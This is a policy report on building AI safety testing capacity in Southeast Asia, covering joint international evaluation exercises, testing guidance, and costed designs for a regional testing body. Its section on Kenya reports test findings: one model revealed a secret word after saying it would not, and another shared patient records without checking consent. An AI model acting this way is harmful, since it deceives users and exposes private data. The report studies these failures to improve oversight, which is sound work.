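### What the cybersecurity tests taught

For the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles, normally with ten attempts at each. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's settings affect its results. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes, and that running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. A small institute could therefore save money by using the lower settings, although more capable models may make better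 use of extra tokens.

Repeating the attempts was still essential. Of the 79 easier puzzles, one model solved 57% on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 49%. The fraud and leak results come from a single run in each language, so a difference of a few points between two languages could easily be luck.

Mistakes in the test setup caused some of the failures. One puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent couldn't download a file that anyone with an ordinary browser could reach. On the easier puzzles, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A capable agent might have found a way around some of these faults, so they do not account for every failure. But an institute that reported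 only the success rates would have understated the models' abilities.

The report contains a mistake of this kind. In its analysis, a higher "temperature", a setting that makes replies more varied, hurt the model it calls E and hardly affected the one it calls F, but its list of conclusions reverses the two. An institute using the result would need to check the figures and not just copy the advice.

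### The 2026 guide

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers to write down what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, begin with a small trial, and keep full records of the model's replies and the automated judge's verdicts. It also advises them to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample.

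Testers often rewrite their prompts or change the settings to get a model's best performance. The guide warns against doing this on the questions used for the final score, because the changes may help only on those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test.

If an institute used 80% of 300 Malay messages for tuning, only about 60 would remain for the final result. At a failure rate of 50%, the margin of error would be nearly 13 percentage points with those 60 messages, compared with under 6 with all 300. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. An institute that tests a hospital's chatbot exactly as patients see it has no prompts to tune, so it can use nearly all 300 messages for the final result.

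A team that downloads a model should also check that its copy works. Compression or a wrong setting can make a model worse without the team noticing, so the guide recommends comparing a few results with published scores. Since developers seldom publish scores for Malay or Thai, a local team might first repeat a few English questions before using its own.

The guide leaves out much of what Southeast Asian institutes most need. It covers existing tests of ability with automated scoring, but not how to build a new test, interpret results, test refusals or attack a model's safeguards. For testing agents, it mostly refers readers elsewhere. It also does not cover what evaluators with little money should do first. France's institute addresses this in a separate article, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The article advises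 evaluators to ask which results would change a decision, and to start with a light test that shows whether a deeper one is worthwhile. For the hospital chatbot, the ministry could decide beforehand how many dangerous replies would lead it to suspend the service.

After Seoul, the members planned to work on further guidance, especially for agents. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises published after July 2025 and found none. The network may have run tests since then without publishing them.

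### What shared software supplies

The institutes used two open-source programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* explains that both include many benchmarks and standard code for sending questions to models, handling errors and recording results. Testers therefore have less code to write and fewer chances to make mistakes in it, and other teams can repeat the test more easily.

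This infrastructure is unusually secure for a new institute because nobody can take back a copy of open-source software, whereas a company can end an account or let free credits expire. Moonshot's public collection also includes the prompts from the second exercise. A Malaysian team could send all 699 to GPT-5.5 for less than $20, using the token counts and prices assumed earlier. Repeating the original test would take more computing power. The report says that both models had 20 to 30 billion parameters, but Mistral Large has 123 billion and would need about four H100 chips just to load.

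Institutes that use the software must supply their own model account, chips and people who speak Thai. The software can run an AI judge, but it cannot guarantee that the judge understands Burmese or decide whether advice on a borderline request is harmful. It also did not prevent the faulty puzzle with the wrong file name, because a program can carry out instructions that contain mistakes. Someone still has to read the records and work out why a model failed.

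### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues' November 2026 study asks how much control participants have over evaluations. Its framework has four parts, which the authors call power, access, adequacy and independence. Roughly, they ask four questions:

- Who decides what to test, and who controls the resources?
- On what terms, and for how long, can evaluators use them?
- Is the test rigorous and suited to the place it is meant to inform?
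- Can evaluators choose, run, publish and continue their work without someone else's approval?

The researchers searched for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three of the researchers independently classified each project and then settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African participants |
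| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint exercise on languages | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya in the joint exercise on agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech study of medical models | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Uhura | African team | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African team | Others | Partial |
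| Qhala's critique of HealthBench | African team | None used | In its critique only |
| Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | African team | None used | In its analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI speech study | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | African team | African team | High |

No team that controlled only the design was more than partly independent. At the other extreme, the Georgia Tech study had no authors at African institutions and took its information on herbal remedies in ten African countries from published literature.

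Without running a model, the Kenyan team on Qhala's project criticised HealthBench, the test used for Fable 5.1's health score, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions. A Thai official worried about dengue could use that critique today. But someone would have to write and run a test based on local guidelines to find out whether it gives different results.

The finding about design is partly circular, as explained earlier, and should also be treated cautiously because the two teams with high independence mostly tested models they had trained or adapted themselves. SAfriSenti's models, for instance, classified the mood of tweets in South African languages. Such a team doesn't need OpenAI's permission to continue. None of the 12 projects shows an African team with high independence testing a foreign company's closed model, which a regulator in Bangkok or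 Manila would often want to do.

### The roles of the ten institutes

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each institute did in the three joint exercises, to see whether these patterns were limited to poor countries. In the table, "other work" means that an institute did translation, marking, design or analysis, but there is no record of it running models.

| Institutes | 2024 pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
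| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Other work | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led | Other work |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Not recorded | Other work | Ran models |
| Canada and Kenya | Not recorded | Other work | Other work |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models. Canada, a rich country, had no recorded role in running models either. It translated and marked replies, wrote the analyses of Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to study the cybersecurity results. A country's income therefore cannot fully explain who ran the models, which also depended on how the leads organised the work.

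The two countries may still have had the same role for different reasons. Canada has strong AI research groups and could presumably have run the tests if it had wanted to. Nobody outside the exercises knows whether Kenya could have run them, or whether either country asked to.

The study relies only on published reports, which may describe the leads' work in more detail than everyone else's. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the other members may have done more than the table suggests. The joint exercises that Kenya took part in also appear among the 12 African projects, so the two parts of the study are not independent. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, who could say whether they chose their roles.

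### Kenya's progress

Kenya has no recorded role in the 2024 pilot, although the American institute tested the model in Swahili. In the second exercise, Kenya's institute assessed the Swahili replies and wrote the section on that language. The institute found replies that mixed languages, and a case in which a model revealed a secret word after replying that it would not.

In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, about 13% of all the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools they needed. Most of the others came from public benchmarks, including the 13 that France contributed. Kenya also translated and marked the Kiswahili tasks and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Its staff are among the report's authors.

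Kenya's section contains findings that a foreign team might have missed or considered unimportant. The smaller model refused none of the 29 openly harmful Kiswahili requests for private information. The larger one shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. Kenya's health ministry could use both findings when writing rules for hospitals that want to buy agents.

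The institutes of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya contributed substantially to the design of the joint testing exercise, though none of them was a lead. Of the four, only Kenya has no record of running models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring rules.

The cost of running the models is very unlikely to have been the main obstacle. At the token counts and prices used earlier for agents, running all 156 Kiswahili tasks once on GPT-5.5 would cost about $130 if each task took ten steps. The institute would also need an engineer to set up the tools and work out why they failed. Hiring one would be worthwhile even if Singapore could do the job more cheaply, because Kenya could then correct a faulty tool the same day and repeat the test when a new model came out.

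### A place for Malaysia or Thailand

Kenya's membership shows that a country does not have to be rich to join the network. Malaysia could send MY-AISafe. Thailand's AI Governance Practice Center could coordinate a team, but it would need engineers from elsewhere. Australia staffed its part of the third exercise this way. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five organisations whose researchers took part, including a national research agency's data unit and a university institute. VISTEC, the Thai research institute that worked on SEA-SafeguardBench, could provide researchers for Thailand's team.

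Suppose a Thai team joins an exercise on fraud. The table applies Adan and colleagues' conditions to its role.

| What the condition requires | What the Thai team could ask for |
| --- | --- |
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | To write the tests on scam calls and decide how much help from a model counts as a failure |
| Each participant has its own access to models and computing | To run the Thai tests from its own account or on its own machines |
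| The access terms are written down and last several years | To test each new version for three years |
| Tasks match local risks, and people check the judge in each language | To use real Thai scams and have people mark 300 Thai replies before anyone trusts the judge |
| Participants may publish separately and keep the materials | To publish the Thai results and rerun the tests without the lead's approval |

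The scoring condition is probably the most valuable. In the third exercise, some agents started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it. Thai police might consider a half-written script for a fake police call useful to a gang, and a team that set the scoring rules could count it as a failure.

If every member led the testing of its own type of harm, though, the exercise would be very large. Ten members who each wrote 100 tasks in ten languages would produce 10,000 versions, about seven times as many as in the fraud and leak part of the third exercise. Each task would also need simulated tools that worked in every language. The members could instead take turns, with two leading each exercise and the others using the leaders' scoring rules to keep the results comparable.

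The team would also have to decide what to share, since real scam scripts could help criminals. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive details. The Thai team could publish its scoring rules and a few harmless examples, and keep the real scripts on a computer it controls.

A new institute is unlikely to get all of this in its first year. It could reasonably start by marking replies, which would teach its staff how others write scoring rules and handle disagreements. Even then, it could ask to run the tests in its own language alongside the lead, as Japan and Australia did in 2025. This would take few extra resources, and a difference between the two sets of results might expose a fault that neither institute would notice alone.

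Without waiting for an invitation, Malaysia's MY-AISafe could download the Malay prompts, correct the translations and run the corrected prompts on a current model with Moonshot. Two Malaysians could mark the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. At three minutes per reply, marking all 699 would take each of them about 35 hours.

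## A regional body and university networks as ways to pool capacity

Two people could mark the 699 Malay replies in about a week, but MY-AISafe would need its neighbours' help to mark replies in Thai, Khmer or Lao. Countries that worked together could also share security engineers and avoid paying separately to test the same model. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which all eleven countries in the region now belong, has agreed to create a body for cooperation on AI safety. University researchers have been pooling language data without that body.

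Yeoh and Tan (2025), in *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, argue that countries should cooperate because AI harms cross borders. For example, scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia use AI to defraud people around the world. They also argue that a bloc of 700 million people can bargain better with technology companies. A joint request for separate safety scores in Thai and Khmer would be harder to ignore than a request from Laos alone. But ASEAN's members compete for investment from the same companies, and a government negotiating with Microsoft over a data centre may not want to sign a letter demanding the company's test results.

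### What ASEAN has agreed

At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, so no government has to take part in a test or act on the result. Its functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. The leaders left their digital ministers to decide how the network would run and who would pay for it, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal.

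Malaysia's government planned to host a permanent secretariat for the network, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). By December the plan also included a governing council of senior officials from the member states, which would set the network's direction while the secretariat ran it. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that the headquarters would open in early 2026, once the digital ministers had approved Malaysia's proposal.

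After the ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that they had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The meeting's joint statement (ASEAN, 2026) includes a commitment to make the network operational but does not mention a secretariat, council, staff or budget for it. The ministers may have approved those details without publishing them, or they may have postponed the decision.

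The launch date has since slipped. The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, had confirmed the plan in August 2025 and that a first rollout was expected by early 2026. In May 2026, Kao said in *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center* (2026) that the network would start "late this year". In July, he again promised in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that it would be formally established before the end of the year. ASEAN's leaders met in Manila in November, but no report of a launch had appeared by early December, so the network is probably not operating yet. Its budget and staff size remain unknown.

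### Who would do the testing

ASEAN already had a group responsible for AI safety. In January 2025, the digital ministers used ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) to extend the remit of the Working Group on AI Governance to safety, laws, regulations and standards. Singapore's IMDA chairs this group. A year later, in ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers gave the working group the lead on AI safety and described the network as one of its supporting mechanisms.

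The clearest evidence on testing is ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026), also from January. The ministers agreed to work with the working group on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN programme on safety testing. They assigned capacity building to a partnership programme with the network. The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would thus mainly train people and connect institutions, while the working group, which Singapore chairs, would handle testing. Neither has a published mandate to run a laboratory.

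Kao gave the network a slightly larger role in May, when he said it could use "regulatory sandbox cooperation" to help test whether AI models comply with rules. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. That could mean serious testing, with outside engineers attacking the product, or just a company demonstration where an official fills in a checklist.

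A network without a laboratory could still save its members money. For example, it could keep a list of who has tested which model in which language, so that a Thai official could check whether anyone had already studied the dengue advice that models give. It could also represent the region abroad. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that an official involved in the project hoped members would gain a "better voice on the global stage". Members would have more influence there if they had their own test results to present.

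### Offers from Japan and China

On 17 November 2026, at a summit in Manila, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that Japan and ASEAN had started a partnership on AI safety and security. She presented it as a response to new dangers from AI's rapid development, according to *ASEAN – Nhật Bản khởi động hợp tác an toàn AI* (2026) ("ASEAN and Japan launch AI safety cooperation") by Sputnik Việt Nam, the Vietnamese service of a Russian state news agency. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) also reports the partnership. Sputnik's account mentions no funding, staff or planned tests, so it is too early to tell whether the partnership will lead to any.

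A day earlier, also in Manila, Malaysia had called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI governance and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). China has already opened an AI centre for the region in Beijing. At its opening in May, Kao said the centre would train ASEAN officials and showcase products for farming, healthcare and transport. He also urged both sides to move beyond governance principles and concentrate on putting AI to use.

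Other partners may contribute too. ASEAN's 2026 plan with the World Bank includes work with the network, South Korea has been discussing cooperation on AI safety, and India has set up a fund for digital projects in the region. In Hanoi, the ministers encouraged foreign partners to help with financing. The network could therefore get most of its money from countries whose companies make or finance the models that its members need to test.

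### What outside money does to independence

Suppose China paid for a sandbox in which the network compared chatbots in Thai, and Alibaba's Qwen gave worse medical advice than its American rivals. The staff would have to decide whether to publish a result that embarrassed their funder. Even if China never complained, staff worried about next year's budget could leave Qwen out of the test. American funding would create the same problem with OpenAI's models. Japan has fewer leading models to protect, though SoftBank, one of its largest technology investors, owns a substantial stake in OpenAI.

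A donor can also influence what counts as safe. Kao said that the sandbox would support a governance framework based on "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". Japan's January statement with ASEAN includes work to align ASEAN's generative AI guide with the Hiroshima Process code, a set of commitments for AI developers that the G7 agreed under Japan's leadership. Borrowing good ideas from either country would do no harm, but ASEAN's testers might measure only what a partner's framework covers, and so lose what Adan and colleagues call design authority.

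A grant that the donor cannot withdraw would secure the testers' resources but not their freedom to choose tests. A regional body could protect that freedom by using only its members' money to test models from a donor's country. It could also limit each donor to a quarter of the budget and keep an equal amount in reserve. With a yearly budget of $1 million, a reserve of $250,000 would let the body work normally for a year after losing any one donor, enough time to find another or plan cuts.

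The same rules should cover companies. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* lists Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. The working group combined its June 2025 meeting with a Microsoft seminar, and its September meeting with a training programme for officials run with Google. The group should choose which models to test without the companies present.

### Two earlier attempts at pooling

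ASEAN has pooled technical work before, with mixed results. In 2022 it agreed to set up a regional computer emergency response team to help national teams share warnings about cyberattacks. Singapore offered to host the facility and promised about $10 million over ten years. All member states have used the information-sharing platform since May 2025, although in January 2026 ministers were still describing progress "towards" full operation. Getting every member onto the platform took nearly three years, even with a willing host and many national teams already in place.

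A centre for public health emergencies has been slower to open fully, despite funding and an obvious need. ASEAN's leaders announced it in November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Japan provided $50 million. Several countries wanted to host it, and in 2022 the health ministers divided it between Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. In October 2025, nearly five years after the announcement, ASEAN (2025) still referred to "ongoing efforts to establish" the centre.

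The response team had an easier task because members kept their own teams and only had to exchange information. The health centre needed an agreement on who would host which functions, and under what legal terms. An AI laboratory would raise the same questions, and a more sensitive one about whose products it may criticise. The response team also shows the risk of relying on one country for funding, because Singapore pays for the facility and could ask its neighbours to take over the cost when the ten years end.

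### What three designs would cost

A regional testing body could be a central laboratory, a group of national centres that accept one another's results, or a small office that buys tests from others. To compare them, suppose the region wants ten new language tests a year, each in five languages, and 20 reruns after updates. At the earlier estimates of $31,100 per new test and $5,300 per rerun, the tests would cost $417,000 a year, including $183,000 for writers, markers and model fees. The table adds the staff and facilities that each design would need. It assumes that each staff member costs $57,000 a year, as before, and that outside firms charge 50% more than a test costs them.

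| Yearly cost | Central laboratory | National centres | Buying office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff | $342,000 (six people) | $684,000 (twelve people in four centres) | $171,000 (three people) |
| Security engineers | $171,000 | $171,000 | None |
| Writers, markers and model fees | $183,000 | $183,000 | In the firms' price |
| Rented chips | $50,000 | $50,000 | In the firms' price |
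| Tests from outside firms | None | None | $626,000 |
| Checks on other centres' results | None | $53,000 | None |
| Management and offices | $250,000 | $57,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $996,000 | $1,198,000 | $872,000 |

The totals are close enough that different assumptions could change their ranking. If the central laboratory had to pay its nine technical and security staff double, its total would rise to about $1.5 million. The buying office looks cheapest partly because it has no sealed facility for testing agents. It would have to pay extra for such tests.

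All three designs are affordable. ASEAN's members normally split its secretariat's budget equally. If they split the laboratory's cost the same way, each would pay about $90,500 a year, which is a significant sum for a digital ministry in Timor-Leste but trivial for one in Indonesia. The whole laboratory would cost less than half of what Malaysia allotted to its National AI Office for 2026. Cost is therefore a poor reason to choose one design over another, and governments should give more weight to who would control the tests.

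### A central laboratory

A central laboratory could employ specialists whom few members could afford alone, and store the prompts, software and logs in one place. Six engineers who work together every day also learn faster than pairs in separate countries. If the laboratory found that its AI judge missed harmful replies in Burmese, it could check the judge's scores for Lao replies the same week.

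A regional body's main weakness would be ASEAN's rule that members decide by consensus. If each of the eleven governments objected to one proposed test in 20, independently of the others, at least one would object to about 43% of proposals. In practice, objections would cluster around the tests that matter most, such as a test of a welfare system that a member was promoting. Myanmar's military-backed government would also have a say over any test of surveillance AI.

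ASEAN sometimes lets a smaller group of members go ahead with an economic commitment, but only if all members agree. It would be better for governments to agree every three years on the laboratory's budget, director and list of subjects. The director would choose which products to test and publish each report after 60 days unless eight members voted to delay it. Governments that guard their sovereignty closely may refuse to give a director this much power. If they refused, the laboratory would probably test foreign models, since this would offend no member, and avoid the local systems used to decide who gets a loan or a benefit.

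The laboratory would also take the longest to set up. Judging by the health centre, members could spend several years settling the laboratory's location and legal status while the models they wanted to test went out of date.

### National centres that accept each other's results

Under the second design, each centre would specialise. Vietnam could test transport systems, which dominate its high-risk list. Thailand could cover scams, using its police and bank records. Malaysia could cover public-service chatbots, and Singapore could cover AI agents. A ministry in Vientiane could then use the Thai centre's report without paying for its own.

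Since 2009, the region's medicines regulators have had an arrangement under which a country accepts another's inspections of drug factories once a panel of experts has confirmed that the other country's inspectors meet a common standard. A factory in Indonesia then does not need a separate inspection by each country it exports to. AI centres could begin in the same way, with experts checking whether each centre can design a test, run it and keep proper records.

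Chatbot tests are harder to share than factory inspections because a chatbot's answers differ between languages and can change with an update. Lao officials could accept the Thai centre's method and its findings about the underlying model, but they would still need to test the chatbot with perhaps 100 questions in Lao. Each test report should therefore state the model version, date, languages and settings it covers, so that other countries know when they can rely on it.

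The centres would also need to check each other's work. Rerunning a test would be a weak check on the scoring, since the chatbot might give different replies. A second centre should instead mark the original replies without seeing the first centre's marks. At three minutes each, one person could mark 300 replies in 15 hours. If the replies were in Thai, the Vietnamese centre would have to hire its own Thai speakers, and any that the Thai centre recommended might be former colleagues of its staff.

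The most likely way for this arrangement to fail is that centres become reluctant to criticise each other's work. Each centre would need the others to accept its reports, so none would gain by exposing another's poor work. After a few years, the members might accept every report, including those no one had read carefully. Publishing how often the first and second markers disagreed would make this harder to hide, and a centre with unusually low agreement could lose its place until it improved.

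Countries can accept the same test results without having identical laws. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) recommends that ASEAN's members harmonise their approaches without imposing uniform rules, which suits this design. Malaysia could use a test result as advice while Vietnam used the same result as part of a conformity assessment. But each country's law would have to permit this, and Vietnam still lacks guidance on accepting foreign assessments. ASEAN's new digital economy agreement is legally binding and covers cooperation on AI, so members could also add a requirement that they consider each other's results.

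This design could start with an agreement between Singapore and Malaysia, without waiting for the other nine members. But Singapore has the only state institute in the region known to be testing models, so it could end up doing nearly all the work while the other centres did very little. Limiting each country to two specialities would leave work for the others, though the first Thai or Vietnamese reports would probably be worse than Singapore's.

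### An office that buys tests

A buying office would be the quickest to set up. Three people could write a specification, invite bids and have a first result in about six months. They would need technical skills, because staff who cannot tell a good test from a bad one will tend to choose the cheapest bid. Members could agree on a yearly budget and leave individual purchases to a board of five technical experts, deciding by majority. Governments may find it easier to delegate decisions about a $31,100 contract than control of a laboratory.

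The office would suit tests that several countries want but none has the staff to run. If Cambodia, Laos and Thailand were considering the same hospital chatbot, the office could buy one test in three languages and give each ministry the full results. This arrangement would work less well after an urgent incident, since inviting bids takes weeks. A standing contract with two suppliers would shorten the delay.

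The five testing firms that Singapore has accredited would be obvious bidders, and most of the budget might go to them. The region would then have test results but few new testers outside Singapore. To prevent this, the office could require every bid to include a team from the country whose language the test covers. It could also make the supplier hand over its code, prompts and logs at the end, so that a team in Phnom Penh, for example, could run the next test itself.

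Singapore's influence will be especially strong in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that its priorities for the year include shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. Singapore also has useful experience to share. In February 2025 it announced a pilot for testing generative AI applications and a joint testing report with Japan, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). But if Singapore chairs both ASEAN and the working group, and its firms sell most of the tests, its neighbours will have little say over what those tests measure. An experienced tester from outside the region, such as from Kenya or Korea, could sit on the board to reduce that dependence.

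### India's partnership with universities

In January 2025 the government of India, a lower-middle-income country, announced an AI safety institute on a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a small central body coordinates work done by universities and other partners. India's institutes of technology already had researchers, students and computers, so the government did not have to build a large laboratory first.

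The government programme behind the institute had chosen 13 projects by October 2025. They include a system for detecting faked voices, a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses, and a study of gender bias in models that advise farmers. The partners on the gender bias study, Digital Futures Lab and Karya, are outside the university system, so this kind of network can also draw on non-profits and data companies.

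The government chose the projects from proposals that researchers had submitted. Most build methods or tools, and relatively few examine a product in use. A health ministry that wants to know whether one chatbot is safe needs the same test run every month, which is less original work. India's model shows how a country with a modest income can organise many researchers quickly, but a regulator that copies it should pay some of the partners to repeat tests.

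Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines each have enough strong universities to try this within their own borders. Laos and Timor-Leste would have very few domestic partners and would benefit more from a regional hub.

### Southeast Asian research networks

The region already has several networks that could do part of the work. SEACrowd, a community of researchers and volunteers, has collected datasets covering nearly 1,000 of the region's languages and tested models in 36 of them. Volunteers who earn enough points for their contributions become co-authors of the resulting paper. This is a clever way to find speakers of small languages without a large budget. It works less well for repeating the same tests, because few people will mark the same 300 replies every month to co-author a paper with no new findings.

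AI Singapore has permanent engineers and state money, so it could train teams elsewhere. It should not lead a regional test that includes its own SEA-LION models.

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, mainly brings people together. It held six round tables between September 2024 and March 2025 and published the resulting report with Brookings, an American think tank. Contributors included officials from Brunei, Cambodia and Timor-Leste, which seldom take part in international testing. It has no known testing laboratory, but it could, for example, put a university in Manila in touch with an official in Phnom Penh who is about to buy a chatbot. The declaration on ASEAN AI Safe names academia and civil society as partners, so such groups have a formal reason to ask for a role.

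Since 2001 Japan has supported AUN/SEED-Net, a programme that has connected engineering schools in Southeast Asia with Japanese universities and paid for more than a thousand postgraduate degrees. Funding doctoral students in AI evaluation might do more for independent testing than a new building in Kuala Lumpur. If the new Japanese partnership funded 20 each year, the region could have about 100 trained specialists within a decade, allowing for four years of study and some who leave.

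### What universities add and what they lack

Universities can bring together an engineer, a doctor and a Khmer speaker without hiring anyone new. Their staff also have a professional reason to publish, which testing firms lack. When a Thai researcher reports a fault in an AI system, colleagues in Malaysia can repeat the work and gain credit for showing that the finding was wrong.

Freedom to publish varies across the region. Researchers in several member countries risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted if they criticise the government. A network can help a little, because a partner in Manila may be able to publish what one in Hanoi cannot. But the partner in Hanoi could still be punished for supplying the data, so partners should agree on authorship and data storage before they start a sensitive study.

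The lack of steady funding is a bigger problem for most teams. A typical research grant lasts two or three years, and the student who wrote the testing software leaves after graduating. The next student may prefer writing new software to repairing the old. Most universities also lack a sealed facility for testing agents, and none can order a bank to hand over its loan records.

A regional office could solve the funding problem with five-year contracts. Paying for two permanent testers at each of four universities would cost $456,000 a year. Adding three office staff, the same test materials and some rented chips would bring the total to about $935,000, only slightly more than buying from firms. Running the ten new tests and 20 reruns would take the time of just over four people, so the eight testers could spend nearly half their time training students, testing agents or responding to incidents.

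A ministry would have to provide the authority. It could appoint the university as its inspector for a particular case, with access to the hospital's logs and instructions, or write that right of access into the hospital's purchase contract. The university should keep the right to publish its findings without the ministry's consent, since the ministry may have bought the chatbot.

### Weighing the options

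The times below are rough estimates, counted from when governments have agreed on the money and rules. Reaching that agreement for a central laboratory could take longer than building the laboratory.

| | Central laboratory | National centres | Office buying from firms | Office funding universities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost | $996,000 | $1,198,000 | $872,000 | $935,000 |
| Time to first result | Two years | Under a year where a team exists | Six months | Six months to a year |
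| Who chooses the tests | A director, if members give up their vetoes | Each centre | A technical board | A technical board and the universities |
| Dependence on Singapore | Moderate | High at first | High | Low to moderate |
| Likeliest failure | One government blocks a report | Centres approve each other's weak work | Firms avoid upsetting the buyer | Staff drift towards new research |

Funding universities through a small office seems the best place to start. It costs about as much as the alternatives, trains people in several countries, and leaves each team able to publish and continue if the office closes. It cannot replace a sealed facility for dangerous agents, but the members could add one later in one country. The strongest university teams could also grow into national centres, which neighbouring countries could then judge partly by the teams' past work.

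Scams would be a good subject for a trial. Every government in the region says it wants to stop them, and ASEAN already has a working group on online scams and a guide that encourages members to share information about them. Four universities could use police and bank records to write 500 requests, test the most popular models in five languages and publish the failure rates. The trial would cost about $31,100, plus a few hundred dollars in fees for each extra model and a further sum for checking its replies. One ministry could pay for this without waiting for ASEAN AI Safe to open. If governments would not let the universities publish even these results, which would mostly embarrass foreign companies, they would be unlikely to let a regional laboratory report on their own welfare or policing systems.
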